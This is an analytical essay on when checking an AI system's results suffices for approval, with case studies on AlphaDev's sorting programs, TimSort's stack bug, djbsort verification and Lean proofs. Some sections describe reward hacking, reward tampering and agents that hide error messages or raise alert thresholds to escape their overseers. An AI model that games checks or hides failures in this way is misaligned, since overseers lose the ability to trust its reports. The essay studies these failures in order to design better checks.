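# When checking results is enough: complete specifications, open-world actions and what an overseer misses

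## Approving a result without understanding how it was reached

An overseer is the person or system that decides whether to accept an AI system's work. In approval by foresight, the overseer approves an action if they predict, before seeing any result, that it is good. In approval on results, the overseer checks the result and approves it if it passes, without needing to know why the method worked. Approval on results takes little effort and allows methods that no human would have proposed, and AI companies have built much of their training on it. Its weakness is that the check may not cover everything the overseer cares about.

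A programmer might ask an AI system for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, while a company might ask one to run its servers for a month. To approve the routine, the programmer needs to know only that it returns the same numbers in order for any list, stays within acceptable limits on time and memory, and does nothing else to the machine. The programmer doesn't need to know why the instructions work. Most people who use the sorting routines that Google DeepMind's AlphaDev system discovered no doubt don't know why those work. At the end of the month, the company has figures for uptime, response times and the hosting bill. All of them could be excellent even if the backups had stopped on day nine and a port was open to the whole internet. To approve the month's work, the company would have to know about the backups, the port and any number of other things that nobody thought to list.

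The two requests differ in how much of what matters anyone can write down. A specification is a precise statement of what a result must satisfy, and it is complete if everything that satisfies it is acceptable for its intended use. The sorting request has a nearly complete specification. It also asks for an artifact, a finished object such as a program or a proof, which the programmer can examine before using it. Running servers is an open-world action, meaning that its effects spread into surroundings that no specification fully describes. Many of those effects have already happened by the time there is a result to check, and some will be side effects, changes that were not part of the stated goal.

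### Reinforcement learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning uses approval to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. If the reward depends only on how an attempt ended, this is reinforcement learning from outcomes. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model produces several candidate solutions to a question, and a program called a verifier gives each one a 1 if it passes or a 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions like the passing ones more likely and solutions like the failing ones less likely.

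*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training that rewarded a model's answers without assessing the content of its reasoning. A verifier compared final mathematical answers with known ones and ran code on test cases. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and each answer's score was its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 pass, each passing answer scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. A second, equally weighted reward went to answers that followed a set layout, with the reasoning marked off from the final answer. During training, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

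Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and since 2025 much of their training has relied on automatic checks of this kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sums up the idea as "check the destination, skip the path". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) traces the trend to OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and finds it at nearly every other major lab a year later.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This is why approving a result without understanding how it was reached is appealing. One of the paper's examples is finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, which can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. The other is Move 37, which the program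 AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match and which no human would have recommended. An overseer who insisted on understanding every move beforehand would have rejected it. But approving moves without understanding them also lets a program exploit a bug in its simulator, and when the move is chosen, such an exploit and a move like Move 37 both look like surprising moves that score well.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one way automatic verification can fail, which is that the model finds solutions that pass without being correct. This is more or less true, but a result can pass and be wrong for several different reasons, which call for different remedies.

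### When approval on results is sound

Let h be the history that an action sets off: everything that follows from it, observed or not, now or later. Let o(h) be the part of h that the overseer checks. J is the judge, a human or a program, which takes o(h) and returns a pass or a fail. V(h) is the value the overseer would assign to h with full knowledge of it. Approval on results is sound if

for every reachable h: if J passes o(h), then V(h) is acceptable.

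A history h is "reachable" if the system could bring it about. An agent with the administrator's password can reach far more histories than a routine that runs in a sealed test environment. A more capable system can also reach more histories, so the same check may be sound for this year's model and unsound for the next.

The condition only rules out false passes. A judge can reject good work without violating it, and a judge that rejects everything satisfies it trivially. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one kind of false rejection, in which correct mathematical answers fail because the model formatted them differently. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) treat false rejections as less serious than false passes, since the system can try again.

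If a specification is complete and the judge tests all of it, the condition holds. Leike and colleagues give a more general existence proof, in which the agent is rewarded if and only if its history belongs to the set of all histories that avoid the problems they list. In the notation above, o(h) is the whole of h and J never errs. A sound check therefore exists in principle, though they acknowledge that this doesn't show anyone can build it.

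In practice, the checked part o(h) is much smaller than the full history h, which limits what any judge can do. If a good history and a bad one look identical in the checked part, any judge J must return the same verdict on both. If J passes them, the condition fails, and if J rejects them, the overseer loses the good one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression: an evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score equally. They call reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check by a route that defeats its purpose, the inevitable consequence of optimising under such compression.

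It is too strong to call hacking inevitable. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every output correctly, and that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur. The condition supports Wahi's point, because missing information does harm only when it would distinguish acceptable from unacceptable histories among the reachable histories that pass. For example, a test of a sorting routine usually ignores variable names, and this doesn't harm users.

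### How the condition fails

Sometimes J misreads adequate evidence, and the remedy is a more careful judge. The month of server management can illustrate all the other failures, which more care alone would not fix.

The checked part may leave out something that matters, as the company's page of figures leaves out the open port. Leike and colleagues warn that if an evaluation neglects one aspect of an outcome, the agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. The effect is often worse than arbitrary, because the agent can improve what is measured at the expense of what isn't. For example, cutting backups reduces the spending shown on the page. The overseer can fix this by checking more, provided that somebody thinks of what to check.

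The overseer may also check too early. Missing backups do no damage until a disk fails, which may be months later. Leike and colleagues give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. The overseer must either wait for such delayed effects or predict them, and predicting them means returning to approval by foresight. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that favours supervising the process over supervising outcomes, contrasts a business adviser trained on decisions that look good in hindsight with one trained on decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. It argues that outcome data for policy and for forecasting over decades range from expensive to impossible to get. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that supervision by advance approval was later also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

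In a third kind of failure, the action itself affects o(h). The agent that runs the servers can also raise the alert threshold, which stops alerts from appearing on the dashboard. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a small example in which an assistant that installs software can discard error messages. The user sees only part of what happened (partial observability) and cannot tell a silent failure from an installation that the assistant never attempted. If the user assumes that no error message means success, training on the user's feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. Adding another log does not help if the agent controls that log too.

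The action can also change J itself. Leike and colleagues distinguish gaming a reward, where the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function measures, from tampering with it, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Their example of tampering is Super Mario World, where a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game and so could, in theory, set a higher score. In 2018 they considered such cases somewhat contrived. A human judge can also change without any tampering. After four weeks of confident, well-written reports, the manager may stop asking about backups, and so judge the month's work less strictly than when the company appointed them.

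Last, the value of a result may depend on how the system made it. Checking all of h is then not enough, because h begins with the action and the result's origin comes before that. For example, two essays can be identical although one author wrote the text and the other copied it. The value is a function V(h, m), where m is how the result was made, and no test of h alone can recover m. A related problem is that answers can be right for the wrong reasons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations for a decision. A verifier that looked only at the outcome did so in 50.4% of pairs, counting ties as half, which is about chance, because good and bad explanations both contained the correct decision word.

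### What selection does to a gap in the check

Defective results that pass a check can be common among approved results even if they are rare among all candidates. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 candidate solutions to a hard problem, as many as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew for each of a set of mathematics problems. Of these, 20 are sound and pass the check, 60 pass despite a hidden defect, such as a security hole that no test covers, and the remaining 9,920 fail. The defective candidates that pass make up only 0.6% of the pool, so an overseer who inspected candidates at random would rarely see one. But the overseer approves from among the 80 that pass, and 60 of those, or 75%, are defective.

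Suppose the system draws candidates from this mixture one at a time and stops when one passes or after a fixed number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Nothing passes | Overseer approves a sound result | Overseer approves a defective result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 44.8% | 13.8% | 41.4% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 25% | 75% |

The odds among approved results stay at three to one however many attempts are made. This is the core of the argument by Stroebl and colleagues, that resampling cannot lower the probability that a passing answer is false. Further search makes the overseer more likely to end up with a passing answer, and so more likely to approve a false one because of the gap in the check. With one attempt the gap hardly matters, because the answer is nearly always wrong and the check rejects it.

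The problem gets worse if the check gives a score and the hidden defect improves it, as when stopping the backups lowers the bill. A search for the highest score among 1,000 candidates then returns a defective one whenever the candidates include one, which happens 99.8% of the time. Training has a similar effect on the model itself. If the model came to produce only passing answers, and training favoured neither sound nor defective passes, the defective ones would rise from 0.6% of its output to 75%. The model does not need to know about the flaw for this to happen. As Wahi observes, keeping the outputs that score highly is enough to concentrate probability on the evaluator's mistakes. Wahi also reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, while the system's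 precision in identifying defects did not change.

Experiments support this arithmetic. Stroebl and colleagues let language models retry programming problems until their code passed a small set of tests, then ran a much larger set on the code that had passed. Weaker models produced false passes at higher rates because they had fewer sound solutions to offset the defective ones. In the example, with 2,000 sound solutions in the pool instead of 20, the same 60 defective ones would make up only 2.9% of what passes. When the researchers applied a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero. Similarly, if a sound result in the example is worth 1 and a defective one −c, each approval is worth 0.25 − 0.75c on average, so searching does net harm once c exceeds one third. The models in that study are old, and current ones would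 find its problems easy, but the calculation still applies to problems hard enough that sound solutions are rare.

The kind of error a verifier makes also matters. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested verifiers of varying quality by having them choose among 32 answers that a small model gave to each school mathematics problem. The model was right 20.9% of the time without selection and 77.2% with a perfect verifier. Flipping a random tenth of the verdicts lowered accuracy to 53.1%, which still preserved most of the gain. A verifier that looked only at the format of the answer reached 21.3%, about the same as with no selection.

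A check must be reliable enough that optimising for it improves the real task, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, a better check that caught 50 of the 60 defective candidates would still leave a third of approvals bad. To bring that share down to 1%, the check could let through only about one defect in 300. This requirement becomes stricter as sound solutions become rarer. Stroebl and colleagues name the proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, as the standard case of a check with no false passes. Such a check would approve none of the 60 defective candidates, so the only drawback of more search would be the extra computing time.

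## A sorting routine

A few lines can specify a sorting routine almost completely, but writing them takes several attempts because each omission allows an unacceptable routine to pass.

### Writing the specification

A sorting routine's output must meet two requirements. No item may be larger than the one after it, and the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with every value occurring exactly as often as before. Without the second requirement, a routine that returned an empty list for every input would pass. If the output only had to contain the same values, a routine could turn 1, 2, 2 into 1, 1, 2. For plain numbers, only one list satisfies both requirements for a given input.

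A routine that loops forever never returns a wrong list, so the specification must also require that the routine finishes without crashing. Even then, a routine could try every rearrangement until it hit the sorted one. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 rearrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 77 years. The specification therefore needs a limit on running time, usually some multiple of n log n for n items, and a similar limit on memory. It must also forbid the routine from affecting anything else on the machine.

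Many users also need stability, which Cohen and Sakaguchi (2024) define in *A bargain for mergesorts (functional pearl)* as preserving the order of equivalent elements. Suppose a shop has a list of orders by date and sorts it by customer. A stable routine keeps each customer's orders in date order, but an unstable one may shuffle them and still sort the list correctly by customer. Stability is easy to forget, and Cohen and Sakaguchi note that most exercises in proving a sorting function correct leave it out.

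All of this assumes that the items can be put in order. If a comparison function places a before b, b before c, and c before a, no output is correct. *Tidbits #2 from JCrete 2022* (2022) describes a short program that repeatedly shuffled and sorted a list of dates. It failed in Java 8 with an error about an inconsistent comparison method, but worked in Java 17. The faulty comparison was in Java's standard library, where one kind of date stored time to the millisecond and a variant of it stored time to the nanosecond. The specification of a sorting routine therefore needs a precondition, a statement of what must be true before the routine runs.

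An overseer can use the specification in two ways. The first is to check each output by comparing neighbouring items and checking that each value occurs as often as it did in the input. This takes little compute and catches any wrong list before anyone uses it, but it doesn't protect against a crash or an endless loop, and it gives no guarantee for the next input. The second is to prove, before using the routine, that it is right for every input. The proof has to cover many inputs at once, because even a list of three 32-bit integers has 2^96 possible values, or about 8 × 10^28, which is too many to try one by one.

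### AlphaDev's reward

Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to search for faster sorting programs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the search as a single-player game played by the AlphaDev system. On each turn, AlphaDev adds one instruction to a program in assembly language, which is close to what the processor executes. An instruction might copy a value into a register (a storage slot inside the processor), compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. Before each turn, AlphaDev receives the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after that program has run on test inputs.

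The reward combined correctness and speed. For correctness, the researchers ran the program on test lists and compared its outputs with the correctly sorted lists. For speed, they either penalised each extra instruction or measured the running time. The reward did not depend on any explanation of the code, so this was a pure case of approval on results.

AlphaDev's programs were as short as the best human ones or shorter:

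| Task | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 items | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 items | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 items | 63 | 115 |

The researchers also proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort exactly three items. The proof covered roughly 10^32 programs and took more than three days. A brute-force proof for four items was infeasible.

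Length is only a stand-in for speed, so the researchers checked how closely the two were correlated. Programs for a fixed number of items execute every instruction in sequence, and for three to seven items the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98. Programs for a varying number of items contain branches, and the correlation was −0.02 for up to four items and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. Rewarding short programs there would have favoured slow ones, so the researchers measured running time on real machines instead.

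They then translated the programs for three, four and five items into C++ and submitted them to LLVM's libc++, a widely used standard library, which adopted them after review. Larger sorting functions call these small ones many times. Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for lists of five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. But in the paper's supplement, one Intel processor took 1.2% longer to sort 262,144 decimal numbers with the new code. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023), a programmer who writes a C library, sorted integers at 255 megabytes per second with small routines of this kind and at 275 without them. Unlike correctness, speed has to be measured separately on each machine.

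### The fragment that seemed to be wrong

One of AlphaDev's discoveries, the "swap move", saves a single instruction in the last part of a program that sorts three items, A, B and C. The standard version computes the smallest of all three for the first place. AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of A and B, which is enough because an earlier comparison has ensured that B ≤ C. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, write that this "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut", and compare it to AlphaGo's Move 37.

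Justine translated the published fragment into working assembly and ran it on {3, 1, 2}. The result was {2, 1, 3}, which is not sorted. The fragment uses four registers, P, Q, R and S, and following it by hand gives the same answer:

| Step | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the three items, and copy the third into S as well | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Put the smaller of the first and third items in R and the larger in S | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
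| If Q is greater than S, copy Q into P and S into Q (1 is not greater than 3, so nothing moves) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write out R, Q, P | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The fragment can move the second item to the end but never to the front, so it fails whenever the second item is the smallest. Checking the other cases shows that Justine's version is reliable only if an earlier step has left the second item larger than the third.

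This is the opposite of the ordering in the paper, where B ≤ C. The input {3, 1, 2} meets the paper's condition, since 1 ≤ 2, and the paper's formulas sort it correctly: min(3, 1) = 1 comes first, max(min(3, 2), 1) = 2 second, and max(3, 2) = 3 last. The difference probably comes from notation. In the paper's supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues define "compare p, q" as testing p against q, whereas the assembler that Justine used tests q against p. This reverses every comparison in the fragment, and therefore the ordering it requires.

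Justine found the explanation in the C++ code that DeepMind had contributed to LLVM, where a comment states that the last two items must already be in order. That code turns {3, 1, 2} into {1, 2, 3}. The paper also mentions this assumption where it explains the swap move, though Justine thought it didn't. If this precondition isn't met, the code can lose an item as well as leave items out of order. For example, it turns {2, 3, 1} into {2, 3, 2}, losing the 1. A reviewer who mistook the fragment for a complete sorting routine would therefore reject good code after testing it, and a programmer who made the same mistake would destroy data.

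### How many tests amount to a proof

Three different values can be arranged in 6 orders. If ties are allowed, there are 13 patterns: those 6, another 6 in which exactly two items are equal, and one in which all three are equal. If every item is either 0 or 1, there are 8 possible lists.

Testing only the 6 orders of distinct values can miss a bug. Suppose a programmer adds a step before Justine's translation that puts the second and third items in descending order. The combined program sorts all 6 orders correctly, as well as every pattern with ties except {1, 2, 2}, which it turns into {1, 2, 1}, replacing a 2 with a 1. AlphaDev's tests would have caught this, because Mankowitz and colleagues ran each candidate on all the patterns, including those with ties.

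For three items, these 13 tests amount to a proof. A program that only copies and compares values goes through the same steps for {10, 700, 42} as for {1, 3, 2}, because only the relative order of the items matters. So the 13 patterns cover all 2^96 lists of three 32-bit integers. If the program could also do arithmetic or compare items with fixed numbers, it could treat 1729 differently from all other numbers and still pass the tests. When the researchers applied AlphaDev to decoding numbers from a compressed format, they tested correctness on 80 inputs that covered common uses, which proves much less than the 13 sorting tests do.

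Like Move 37, the swap move looked wrong, but here the tests are exhaustive, so an overseer can tell whether the move is a shortcut or an error without understanding it.

The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of items:

| Items | Orders of distinct values | Patterns with ties | Lists of zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 16 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | 64 |
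| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

The last column matters because of the 0-1 principle, which applies to programs that only take the smaller or the larger of two values, in a sequence fixed in advance. If such a program sorts every list of zeros and ones, it sorts every list. The documentation of djbsort, a library for sorting integers, explains why. Suppose the program gets some list wrong and puts 27 before 18. Suppose we then replace every item in the input with 1 if it is at least 27 and with 0 otherwise. Taking the larger of two numbers and then replacing it gives the same result as replacing both and then taking the larger, and the same is true of the smaller. So the program puts a 1 before a 0 on the new list, which means it fails to sort a list of zeros and ones.

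AlphaDev's programs use conditional copying, which is more flexible than taking the smaller or larger of two values, and the principle can fail for them. Mankowitz and colleagues give a program of 26 instructions that sorts every list of four zeros and ones but fails on {4, 3, 2, 1}. The program puts the third item first whenever that item is smaller than the larger of the second and fourth. Among zeros and ones, an item that is smaller than another must be a 0, so it belongs at the front. In {4, 3, 2, 1}, the third item, 2, is smaller than 3, so the program puts it first even though 1 belongs there, and returns {2, 2, 3, 4}.

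The same 16 tests therefore fully check one class of programs but not another. The researchers proved that the principle holds again if every conditional copy involves only values within the range of the two just compared. They also found a way to enforce this restriction using only lists of zeros and ones. This let AlphaDev search for programs that sort up to eight items, although the restriction might exclude some of the shortest programs.

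### Proofs about compiled code

Even the 0-1 principle leaves too many tests for long lists, since there are about 10^308 lists of 1,024 zeros and ones. The verification tools that come with the 2026 releases of djbsort get around this by using the structure of the library's algorithm, which repeatedly merges two sorted lists into one. A merging step needs far fewer tests than a whole sort. Four tests are enough to prove that a program of this type correctly merges any 3 sorted items with any 5 other sorted items. The short list in these tests is 0 1 2, 0 1 7, 0 6 7 and 5 6 7 in turn, and the long list holds the remaining numbers from 0 to 7.

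The tools work on the compiled machine code, so they would also catch errors introduced by the compiler. One tool unrolls the machine code for a given list length into a single series of operations. Another rewrites these operations as a sequence of minimums and maximums. A third splits the sequence into merging steps and tests each one. If the tests succeed, the code correctly sorts every possible list of that length.

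On a server with two 64-core processors, the tools checked four implementations for every list length from 0 to 64 in 22 seconds. Checking all lengths up to 256 took under 4 minutes, and checking all lengths up to 1,024 took about 71 minutes. All 4,100 checks in the longest run succeeded. Each proof covers only one length, and very long lists still require a lot of memory, more than 512 gigabytes at length 8,192.

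These proofs depend on the tools being right. A wrong rewriting rule could turn faulty code into a correct-looking sequence, so djbsort includes a script that checks the rules with a solver that covers all possible inputs. The mathematics behind a check can also be wrong. According to the documentation, a 1987 paper on merging gave a set of tests that was one test short, and a 2007 paper has a correct set. The tools can also reject correct code, as they did during development with a routine for 32-bit ARM processors, because they did not recognise how the compiler had expressed a minimum.

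### The errors in TimSort

Tim Peters designed TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. Its history shows that code used by billions of devices can contain an error for years without ever returning a wrong list.

TimSort divides a list into runs, which are stretches that are already sorted, and merges them in pairs. It records the lengths of the runs still to be merged on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. Each run on the stack was meant to be longer than the next two put together. If this holds, the lengths grow so fast that a few dozen entries are enough for any list, and the Java version reserved space for at most 40.

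After adding a run, however, TimSort checked the rule only for the last three runs. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give an example with runs of lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, TimSort merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three now satisfy the rule, so it stops without checking the 120, which breaks the rule because it is less than 80 + 45. By repeating this pattern, the researchers built a list of 67,108,864 items that needed 41 entries on the stack and crashed Java's sorting function.

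As de Gouw and de Boer recount, the group set out to prove TimSort correct and couldn't, because the rule they needed was false. Checking outputs would not have revealed the resulting crash, since every list TimSort did return was sorted. Random testing would have been very unlikely to trigger it, because it happens only on an enormous list with a special structure. The group found it by attempting a proof, which had to account for every input, including those nobody would think to try.

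The researchers proposed two fixes. The first was to check the last four runs, which restores the rule, and they used a verification tool to prove that this version finishes without an error. The second was to reserve more space. Python adopted the first fix. The developers of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, chose the second and raised the limit from 40 to 49. During the review, one developer asked where 49 came from and how anyone knew it was big enough. In *8072909*, a message to the developers' mailing list, Priima (2015) answered that the researchers' paper mentioned the number and that a test with more than two billion items had passed.

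An array of 49 entries was not big enough. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) found a list that needs 50 while studying how long the algorithm takes, in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*. They traced the mistake to a lemma in the earlier paper that the rule could not fail for two neighbouring runs in the stack. The earlier researchers had proved that lemma by hand, and their machine-checked proof covered only the other remedy. Auger and colleagues reported the problem, and the resulting OpenJDK bug report, *JDK 8203864*, lists it as fixed in versions 11.0.1 and 12. The reviewers had therefore approved 49 entries based on a test that missed the worst case and an argument that nobody had checked by machine.

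The same work also proved that TimSort runs in time proportional to n log n. Peters had announced this running time without giving a proof, and Auger and colleagues believe theirs was the first, more than ten years after major languages had adopted TimSort. Until then, users relied on this part of the specification because the routine had always been fast.

"Verified" means only that someone has proved that a program meets a particular set of requirements. De Gouw and colleagues proved that their corrected version finishes and throws no exceptions, but they state that they did not prove that its output is sorted or is a rearrangement of the input. Zhang, Zhao and Sanan (2018), in *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL*, likewise concentrate on the rule for the stack. They wrote the final C code by hand from the version they had verified, and tested it on random inputs. By contrast,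 Cohen and Sakaguchi give machine-checked proofs that a range of simpler merging algorithms are correct and stable.

Code can also be correct when its stated explanation is wrong. In *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich proved that another sorting routine in the Java library is correct. They also found that a condition inside a loop, which the programmers had written in the source code as always true, is sometimes false. The proof was enough to approve the routine, though an overseer who insisted on an accurate explanation would have had reason to reject it.

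### Complete for which use?

Whether a specification is complete depends on what the routine is for. Stability matters when sorting records but not plain numbers, because nobody can tell one 5 from another. Given two orders from customer 1 followed by one from customer 2, the C++ fragment that Justine quotes swaps the first two, although its precondition holds and the list is already sorted. The C++ standard does not require its ordinary sorting function to be stable and provides a separate function that is. A programmer who moved from sorting numbers to sorting orders could therefore break something with a routine that met its specification.

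When a sorting routine handles secret data, its running time must not reveal anything about that data. Some cryptographic programs sort secret numbers, and an attacker who cannot see the numbers may be able to measure how long the sorting takes. TimSort would be a poor choice for this because its running time depends heavily on how ordered the list already is. In the cost model that Auger and colleagues use, a list of about a million items that is already in order needs no merging. If the same items form 1,024 sorted stretches of equal length, merging moves each item ten times. This variation benefits ordinary users, since many real lists are partly sorted, but an attacker could use it to learn something about the order of secret numbers.

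The specification for ordinary use sets an upper limit on running time, and the routine may finish sooner. When the data is secret, the running time must not depend on the values, so any two lists of the same length should take equally long. No single run can show whether this holds, because it requires comparing runs. An overseer who checked every output and confirmed that every run met the time limit could still approve a routine that leaks information about the data through its running time.

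djbsort avoids the most obvious leak by design. For each list length it carries out a fixed sequence of minimums and maximums, whatever the numbers are. AlphaDev's programs for a fixed number of items also execute the same instructions every time, although the reward did not ask for this. The larger library function that calls them does not, since it divides a long list according to how the items compare. It can pass every test of sorting and still be unsafe for secret numbers.

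## A mathematical proof checked by computer

For someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, the specification is just that the result must be a valid proof of the statement. It doesn't need to cover timing leaks or side effects, because a theorem has no running time and changes nothing on the machine that stores it. Mathematicians have always checked proofs by reading them, which is slow and sometimes misses errors. A proof assistant is a program that does the checking instead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and many mathematicians use one called Lean.

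### What the kernel checks

In a programming language, a type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. Lean treats every mathematical statement as a type and every proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function h that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check that applying h to p gives a proof of Q, Lean only has to confirm that h takes proofs of P and that p is one.

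A small part of Lean, the kernel, repeats such checks through the whole proof, down to the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three axioms are standard. Hardly anyone writes these proof objects by hand. People and AI systems instead write commands called tactics, which search for pieces of the proof and construct them. A tactic can have bugs without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever it constructs. An author can fill a gap with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. A separate command lists every axiom that a proof depends on, including any "sorry".

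An overseer therefore needs to know that the kernel accepted the proof, that the list of axioms contains nothing unusual, and that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. It makes no difference whether the proof came from insight, luck or a million failed attempts.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how much an overseer can ignore when a computer checks the proof. The conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. Ripples from a ring can meet for an instant in a tall peak at its centre. Roughly, the conjecture says that a wave cannot stay that concentrated, so its size over a stretch of time stays within a limit set by the size of the starting wave. It implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians had settled that conjecture in three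 dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on October 18, 2026, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A Lean version followed a day later, and OpenAI published both on October 26.

Anyone can check the Lean version of the proof by running the kernel on their own computer, so other mathematicians don't have to wait for specialists to work through the argument before relying on it. They also don't have to trust OpenAI, its models or any account of how the models found the proof.

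Mathematicians already rely on Lean in this way. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite, Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen responds to an OpenAI proof of a result that Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen presumes the proof is correct because there is supposedly a Lean version, and expects to need time to digest it.

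### A correct proof of the wrong statement

According to Naskrecki's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee is that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. This match in meaning is called faithfulness.

In late 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, solved one version of problem 124 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For the numbers 3, 4 and 7, the problem asks whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of their powers, using each power at most once. It asks the same for every set of numbers d that are at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

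The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. Since 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰ all equal 1, counting it provides three 1s to add with. The available powers, in order, are then

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

A list like this can produce every whole number if each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. Suppose the next entry is x. The powers of 3 before it add up to at least (x − 1)/2, because 1 + 3 + … + 3^(m−1) equals (3^m − 1)/2 and the next power of 3 is at least x. Similarly, the powers of 4 add up to at least (x − 1)/3 and the powers of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6. The total is at least x − 1, which is enough. The same argument works for any set of numbers that meets the condition.

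In 1996 Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question, in which the 1s, and any number of the other small powers, are unavailable. Without the 1s, the total in the example is only guaranteed to reach x − 4, and the argument fails. Erdős later restated the problem in a form that allowed the 1s, and Aristotle proved a formal version of that restatement. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, and the formal statement matched something Erdős had published, but the proof did not answer the question people had found hard. A better proof checker would not have detected the difference, but someone who compared the formal statement with the 1996 paper could have.

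A formal statement can contain a worse error than this. The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function f on an interval from a to b, endpoints included, reaches a highest value somewhere on that interval. The first line below expresses this conclusion in Lean. The second line uses the same symbols but reverses the order of the two quantifiers, "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀).

```
∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ f c
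∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ f c
```

In the first line, a single point c must work for every x. In the second, c can depend on x, so choosing c = x proves it, because f(x) ≤ f(x). This proof works for every function, including those with no highest value. For example, let f(x) = x for x from 0 up to but not including 1, and let f(1) = 0. The values get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so the first line is false for this function, though the second is true. A system asked to prove the second line would succeed at once, and the kernel would accept the proof.

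The local smoothing conjecture could be misstated in the same way. The conjecture is that there is a constant C such that, for every starting wave, the wave's size over a stretch of time is at most C times its size at the start. If a formal version let C depend on the wave, C could be the ratio of the two sizes, and the statement would be trivial to prove. A reader of a Lean proof of local smoothing should therefore look first at where C appears in the statement.

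### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems translate statements unfaithfully. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks, on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra, and asked AI systems to write each one in Lean without a proof. Their best system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search for existing definitions and try again after reading Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 198 compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well-formed. Two language models, GPT-5.2 itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded these 198 for faithfulness, and only 131 received at least 9 out of 10 from both.

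Three human reviewers, who did not know the models' verdicts, examined all 67 that compiled and failed:

| Outcome | Translations |
|---|---|
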